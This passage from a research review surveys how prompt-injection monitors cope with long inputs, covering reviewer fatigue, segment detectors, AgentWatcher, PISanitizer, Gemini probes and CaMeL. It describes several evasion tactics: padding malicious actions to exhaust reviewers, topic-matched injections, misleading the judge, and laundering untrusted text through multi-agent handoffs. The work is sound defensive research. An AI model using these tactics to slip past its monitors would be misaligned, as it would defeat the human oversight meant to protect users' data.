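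*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how such an attack might work. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until its reliability reaches 20%. A guard model scores 125 agent actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. The table compares the safest setting with one that sends every action to the reviewer.

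| Reviews before reliability falls | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action is worse in each case because the reviewer is exhausted by the time many of the dangerous actions arrive. An attacker can exploit this by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a guard that sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions.

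These figures come from a simulation with no human participants, and they depend on the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, which is unrealistic because Yan's participants made many mistakes within 18 actions. Still, the simulation shows a risk that a test of the agent alone would miss. Harmless text or actions could help an attacker by tiring the person who checks the agent, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

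The reviewer may also lack the evidence to judge an action. Suppose the email assistant asks for permission to forward the signed lease. The request looks like ordinary office business unless the user can see that it originated in message 41, which came from an outside address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about agent approvals in general. It also cites a study by Li and colleagues in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. In another study it cites, by Tang and colleagues, supervising an agent on a screen helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention.

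A reviewer who reads the log after a task can see how an action came about, but the log may be long and any harm may already be done. Some studies of this kind of review still use human judgments as the standard. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a language model judge with human reviewers on conversations from working transaction agents, and separated faults visible within one turn from those that depend on information from several turns. The study measured the judge's misses against the faults people found, so it cannot show how many faults the people missed.

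## Monitor designs tried on long inputs

A monitor can check a long inbox or log in pieces, look only at the passages that led to an action, or delete suspicious passages before the agent sees them. Researchers have tested all three designs on long inputs, mostly of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, and several kept attack success close to zero. Other designs restrict what an agent can do after it reads a stranger's text, so they can stop an attack even if nobody has noticed it.

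### Splitting the text into segments

One remedy for dilution is to score a text in segments and flag it if any segment looks suspicious. Liu and colleagues tried this with the detectors in LongPIBench. With smaller segments, most detectors missed fewer injections but raised many more false alarms. No detector reached a good balance between missed injections and false alarms at any segment size.

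The rise in false alarms follows from simple arithmetic. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of clean segments, and its errors are independent, the share of clean texts with m segments that it flags is

1 − (1 − p)^m

A text of 100,000 tokens splits into 200 segments of 500 tokens. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of segments, it will flag at least one segment in 87% of clean texts (1 − 0.99^200). To reduce that to 5% of clean texts, it can wrongly flag no more than about 0.026% of segments, or one in 3,900.

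An operator can achieve this by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more injections. The last column below shows how many it would still catch if it were as sensitive as the detector in the earlier signal detection example (d′ = 2.12).

| Text length in tokens | Segments | Clean texts flagged at 1% per segment | Rate per segment needed to flag 5% of clean texts | Injections caught at that rate |
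|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.51% | 33% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 33% | 0.13% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 87% | 0.026% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.0026% | 3% |

The detector in this example is equally sensitive in every segment, so dilution does not affect it. It catches fewer injections in long texts only because the operator has to set a much stricter criterion.

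In practice, false alarms are not independent across segments, because they often come from a document's format or subject. A detector may therefore flag many segments of one clean text and none of another. If the errors cluster completely, a detector that flags 1% of clean segments also flags 1% of clean texts, whatever their length. In the study by Heimann and colleagues, for example, Prompt Guard 2 rarely flagged the clean contracts, despite their many segments. Developers need to measure false alarms on whole documents, because the rate per segment may not predict the rate per document.

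Splitting the input into segments can also cut an injection into two halves that each look harmless. Overlapping segments avoid this but require more checks, which take time. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PromptLocate, which classifies many segments to find an injected passage, took between 10 and 13 minutes per input, compared with about 10 seconds for the same model with no defence.

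PromptLocate kept attack success at 7% or less in these tests, but it also damaged clean texts. In one task, the model had to identify which of 30 Wikipedia paragraphs matched a summary. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 27% when PromptLocate was running, even with no attack. The detector that PromptLocate relies on flagged every clean text, so PromptLocate deleted harmless passages.

A better judge would make it more practical to check text in segments. Claude Opus 4.8 did very well on contracts split this way, but a 100,000-token text would need about 200 calls to a large model.

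### Checking only what drove the action

Suppose the email assistant has read all sixty messages and proposes to forward the lease to an outside address. A monitor could identify which parts of the thread led to this action and check only those. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *AgentWatcher*.

AgentWatcher first gives a small language model the user's request, everything the agent has retrieved and the proposed action. In a single pass, it records the attention weight from each token of the action to each token of the retrieved text. It then averages these weights over all layers, attention heads and action tokens to get one score, a, for each retrieved token.

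Individual scores are noisy, because models often concentrate attention on a few tokens such as full stops. AgentWatcher therefore slides a window of ten tokens along the text and calculates the average score in each position:

S(i) = (a_i + a_(i+1) + … + a_(i+9)) / 10

It takes the window with the highest average and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three non-overlapping excerpts, which total 630 tokens whether the thread has 5,000 tokens or 500,000.

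A second model, the judge, then receives the excerpts, a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. One rule defines an injection as text that gives the agent instructions and takes control away from the original task. Another exempts harmless instructions that the task requires. The judge writes a short explanation, then either answers "no" or quotes the injected text.

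This design should be fairly resistant to ordinary dilution. Harmless text lowers the attention weights of all other tokens, but AgentWatcher ranks passages against each other and has no minimum score. A greater risk is that several legitimate requests in a thread receive more attention than message 41 and fill all three excerpts.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on AgentDojo and on six sets of long documents from LongBench, a collection of tasks such as summarising reports and completing code. The table shows attack success rates, and those for the long documents are averages over the six sets. The "combined" attack adds several tricks to the instruction, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished.

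| Defence | Long documents, plain instruction | Long documents, combined attack | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 22% |
| PromptArmor | 38% | 55% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 11% | 0.5% | 7% |
| AgentWatcher's judge, whole text | 6% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AgentWatcher's judge, excerpts only | 3% | 0.3% | 1% |

The monitor hardly affected legitimate work. On AgentDojo without attacks, the agent's score fell from 73% to 71%, and on the long documents it changed by no more than one point.

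The last two rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Without the step that selects excerpts, the judge read the whole text and did nearly as well. The largest difference was in code completion, where plain instructions succeeded 10% of the time against the judge with the whole text and 3% against the judge with excerpts.

This result suggests that length was not a serious obstacle for a judge that reasons about explicit rules, although Wang and colleagues present their design as an answer to detectors that fail on long inputs. LongBench inputs range from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, according to Geng and colleagues, so excerpts could matter more for inputs of 500,000 tokens.

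The kind of judge made a much larger difference. PromptArmor also asks a language model to find and remove injected text, but it barely reduced attack success on long documents. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a general safety model that accepts custom rules, did far better. These systems differ in both their models and their prompts, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. AgentWatcher's extra training explains little of its success, because even without that training its judge kept attack success at 7% or less on every long-document set.

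AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds on average for each check, so an agent that makes 60 tool calls would wait more than eight minutes if it checked every one. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that users list risky actions, such as running commands or opening credentials, and check only those. For very long tasks, they suggest searching only the most recent tool outputs. That would save time, but the search would miss an injection that the agent read fifty steps earlier and is only now following.

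The rules can also create gaps. For agents that use tools, AgentWatcher treats content from a source named in the user's request as harmless. If the user asks for Alice's email, for example, the judge should not treat Alice's instructions as an injection. This avoids false alarms, but it would also help an attacker who controls Alice's account. A request to summarize a thread also names the thread as the source, so a literal reading of the rule could exempt message 41.

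Attacks aimed at the judge sometimes succeeded. In the code completion task, two automated methods that revised the injection to fool both the agent and the judge succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% without a defence. The best handwritten attack was a statement to the judge that only deleting a database counts as an injection, and it succeeded 9% of the time.

AgentWatcher is also better suited to stopping attacks than to reporting them, because its excerpts show what influenced the agent's action. If the assistant ignores message 41 and writes an ordinary summary, that message may not appear in any excerpt, and the user may never learn that someone tried to steal the lease.

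### Keeping only relevant sentences

The filter in *MINE* keeps only the sentences that best match the user's question, on the assumption that an injected command will be about something else. It includes no step for detecting attacks.

The filter splits the text at sentence boundaries and joins short sentences until each piece has at least 50 characters. A small model then turns the question and each piece into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The filter looks for a set of pieces with a high value of

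−½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4V

Here s is the similarity between the question and the average of the selected pieces, and V measures how far the pieces are spread around that average. The first term rewards relevance, and the second penalises pieces that don't belong with the others.

For example, a set of sentences with s = 0.8 and V = 0.3 has a value of 0.51 − 0.12 = 0.39. If adding an injected advertisement lowers s to 0.75 and raises V to 0.45, the value falls to 0.41 − 0.18 = 0.23, so the filter ranks the set without the advertisement higher.

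The filter gives every piece an equal weight, then adjusts all the weights over 20 steps to increase the value. Comparing every possible set would take far too long, since even 100 pieces have more than 10^30 combinations. The filter keeps the pieces with the highest final weights, five for a short text or 40 for a long one, and gives them to the model with the most relevant first.

Removing the penalty for spread raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.2 3B from 0.5% to 12.0% on short passages. The filter also speeds up answers because it leaves the model much less text to process. On clean long passages, Llama 3.1 70B took 0.78 seconds to answer with the filter, compared with 1.13 seconds when the prompt repeated the question after the full text.

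Ordinary attacks almost always failed at both lengths, but an attacker who knows how the filter works can write an injection about the same subject as the document. *MINE* tested such an attack by planting two matching passages at opposite ends of each text. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B.

| Defence | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.9% |
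| Question repeated after the text | 16.3% | 39.8% |
| *MINE*'s filter | 4.8% | 23.2% |

The share of questions the model answered correctly with the filter also fell, from 85.5% on short passages to 65.1% on long ones. The filter keeps eight times as many pieces from a long text, which probably gives a well-disguised injection more chances to get through. Longer text seems to help the attacker here, but this may be because the filter keeps more pieces rather than because the model pays less attention.

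The filter also needs a specific question. For "Who designed the Oriental Courts?", it can pick out a few useful sentences, but for "summarise this thread", almost every message is relevant. Message 41 mentions a lease in a thread about an office move, so it could easily pass the filter. If the filter did remove it, nobody would receive a warning.

The method can work on an agent's tool outputs, at least short ones. In InjecAgent, a test with injections in single tool responses, the method cut attack success against Qwen3 30B from 98.8% to 0.1%. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 96.5% to 2.1%, but the share of the agent's replies in the required format also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%.

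### Obeying the text to find the command

Before the main model reads a document, PISanitizer gives the document to a smaller model with an order to follow any instructions in it. PISanitizer then deletes the passage that the smaller model was about to obey.

The smaller model generates only one token. PISanitizer measures the attention from this token to each token in the document, averages the heads within each layer, and keeps the highest layer average for each document token. Taking the highest value prevents uninformative layers from hiding a strong signal in one layer. It then smooths the scores, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the strongest group if its score exceeds a threshold. It repeats the process up to five times in case the document contains several injections.

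An attacker's forceful command is more likely to control the main model, but it also attracts more attention from the smaller model and is easier to delete.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on LongBench documents with six kinds of attack, including one that uses optimisation to find effective strings of characters. PISanitizer reduced the highest attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 100% to no more than 4%. On code completion, it reduced one attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 68% to zero. Cleaning a document took about 1.8 seconds.

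PISanitizer removed 90% of the injected tokens on average, and about 80% of what it deleted was injected text. On clean documents, it deleted fewer than one token on average. Code was more fragile than prose. Llama's code completion score was 0.35 to 0.40 on code that had been attacked and then cleaned, compared with 0.42 on unattacked code.

On the same documents, DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged every clean text, and Prompt Guard missed between 50% and 99% of injections. Attention Tracker and PISanitizer both use attention, but Attention Tracker measures how much of it the user's instruction has lost, whereas PISanitizer looks for a local peak. Attention can therefore be a useful signal in long texts even though Attention Tracker failed. According to the dilution formula, PISanitizer could also fail as inputs grow, because it requires the peak to exceed a fixed threshold. An injection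 that stands out in 20,000 tokens might fall below that threshold in a million, but the experiments did not test inputs that long.

Geng and colleagues also tried six attacks designed to get around PISanitizer. One put meaningless letters between the words of the command to break up the attention peaks, and another optimized the command to attract less attention. None succeeded more than 4% of the time. The tests used one set of questions about Wikipedia articles, so they are weak evidence of how well an attacker would do in a busy inbox.

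An inbox is difficult for PISanitizer because it contains legitimate commands. Geng and colleagues assume that the text being processed is data and normally contains no instructions. In the office move thread, a model told to follow every instruction might attend most strongly to a colleague's request to confirm the parking spaces. PISanitizer could then delete that request, and the summary would omit something the user needs to do. Testing it on clean threads full of requests would show how often this happens.

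### Probes inside Gemini

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. PIShield also uses activations to detect injections. A probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, far longer than those in the other studies. The probes looked for users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not for injections. Most of the training examples were short, and none were long. For the long tests, they surrounded harmful requests with code from public software projects.

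| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe that adds up the highest single-token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
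| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe failed because it averages the scores of all tokens, and a 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token input. The attention probe gives important tokens more weight in the average, but in long inputs the harmless code still outweighed the request.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways to reduce misses on long inputs. Training the attention probe on long inputs lowered its miss rate to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. A different design gave a similar result when trained only on short examples. It slides a ten-token window along the input, calculates a weighted average inside each window and uses the highest average as its score, so text outside a window can't lower that window's average.

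Taking the highest score has the same drawback as checking many segments, because among a million tokens at least one may look suspicious by chance. The probe that used the highest single-token score caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of clean inputs. Averaging over ten tokens removed most of these false alarms, presumably because a real request produces several suspicious tokens in a row.

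The judges provide more evidence that length affects weak models most. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about as many long attacks as short ones, whereas the cheaper Flash Lite missed more than half of the long ones. But the long and short tests used different harmful requests, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of length. The requests also appeared only at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, and a request deep in the middle might be harder to find.

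A probe can score every input and pass a judge only those whose scores are not clearly safe or harmful. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. False alarms on ordinary requests counted as the worst kind of error. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google has since used probes of this kind to detect misuse of Gemini.

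When another model rewrote the short harmful requests as stories, the ten-token probe missed 42.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

These results are a strong reason to test similar probes on injections, although an injection probe would also need to detect who is making the request.

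### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A system that never lets untrusted text determine its actions can remain safe even if it misses an injection. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tools to use and their order. It never reads the emails or web pages. A second, quarantined model reads that material to summarise it or extract facts, but it cannot use any tools. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every tool call.

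For the thread about the office move, the program would fetch the messages, ask the quarantined model for a summary and show the result to the user. Message 41 might change the wording of the summary, but the program has no step that forwards a file, and the quarantined model can't add one. This is true for sixty messages or sixty thousand, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising the injection. This conclusion is based on the design rather than on tests at different lengths.

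According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable agent performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it.

The remaining attacks exploit the way agents pass text to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the same information to an outside email address. The coordinating agent obtained the data, summarised it and passed the summary to a third agent as part of an instruction. That agent treated the whole message as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injection and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

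All three agents were using CaMeL correctly, but the text had gone from untrusted to trusted as it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team has this weakness if it uses a tool that returns untrusted text. Their solution, which sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, reduced attack success to 0.0%. Developers who divide a long task among several agents to keep each context short would need similar protection.

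CaMeL makes agents less useful because a planning model that can't read a document also can't follow legitimate instructions in it. If a user asks a coding agent to install a program by following its README, the agent has to take its next steps from a stranger's text, which CaMeL prevents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version for teams also made agents less successful at legitimate tasks, though the loss tended to shrink in more capable models and was modest in the strongest.

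CaMeL also does little against attacks that change only the content of an answer. In LongPIBench's paper review task, for example, the injection changes only the rating, so the agent makes no forbidden tool call. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assistant emails the correct person but includes the attacker's advertisement in the text. Like Geng and colleagues, they also argue that security rules are hard to write for many different tasks. Both groups are promoting rival defences, but the objection is reasonable.

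CaMeL does not tell the user about an attack either. A developer could add a judge that reads the thread and reports suspicious messages. The lease would still be safe if the judge missed message 41, and a false alarm would take some of the user's time. This combination seems sensible, but these studies did not test it on long inputs.

### Which recommendations have been tested

Some advice for developers comes directly from experiments with long inputs, while other advice is inferred from short tests, a related problem or the design itself.

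| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use a judge that reasons about explicit rules | Tested on injections in LongBench documents |
| Show the judge only the text that drove the action | Tested on the same documents, with a small benefit |
| Set a detector's threshold using whole documents | Inferred from the arithmetic and supported by LongPIBench's trade-off |
| Score short windows inside a probe, or train it on long inputs | Tested at up to about a million tokens, but on harmful requests from users |
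| Send only uncertain cases to an expensive judge | Tested on harmful requests from users, not on injections |
| Check only risky actions | Proposed for AgentWatcher to save time, not tested |
| Search only recent tool outputs | Proposed for AgentWatcher, not tested, and likely to miss older injections |
| Keep untrusted text away from the model that plans actions | Tested on agent tasks, with its independence from length inferred from the design |
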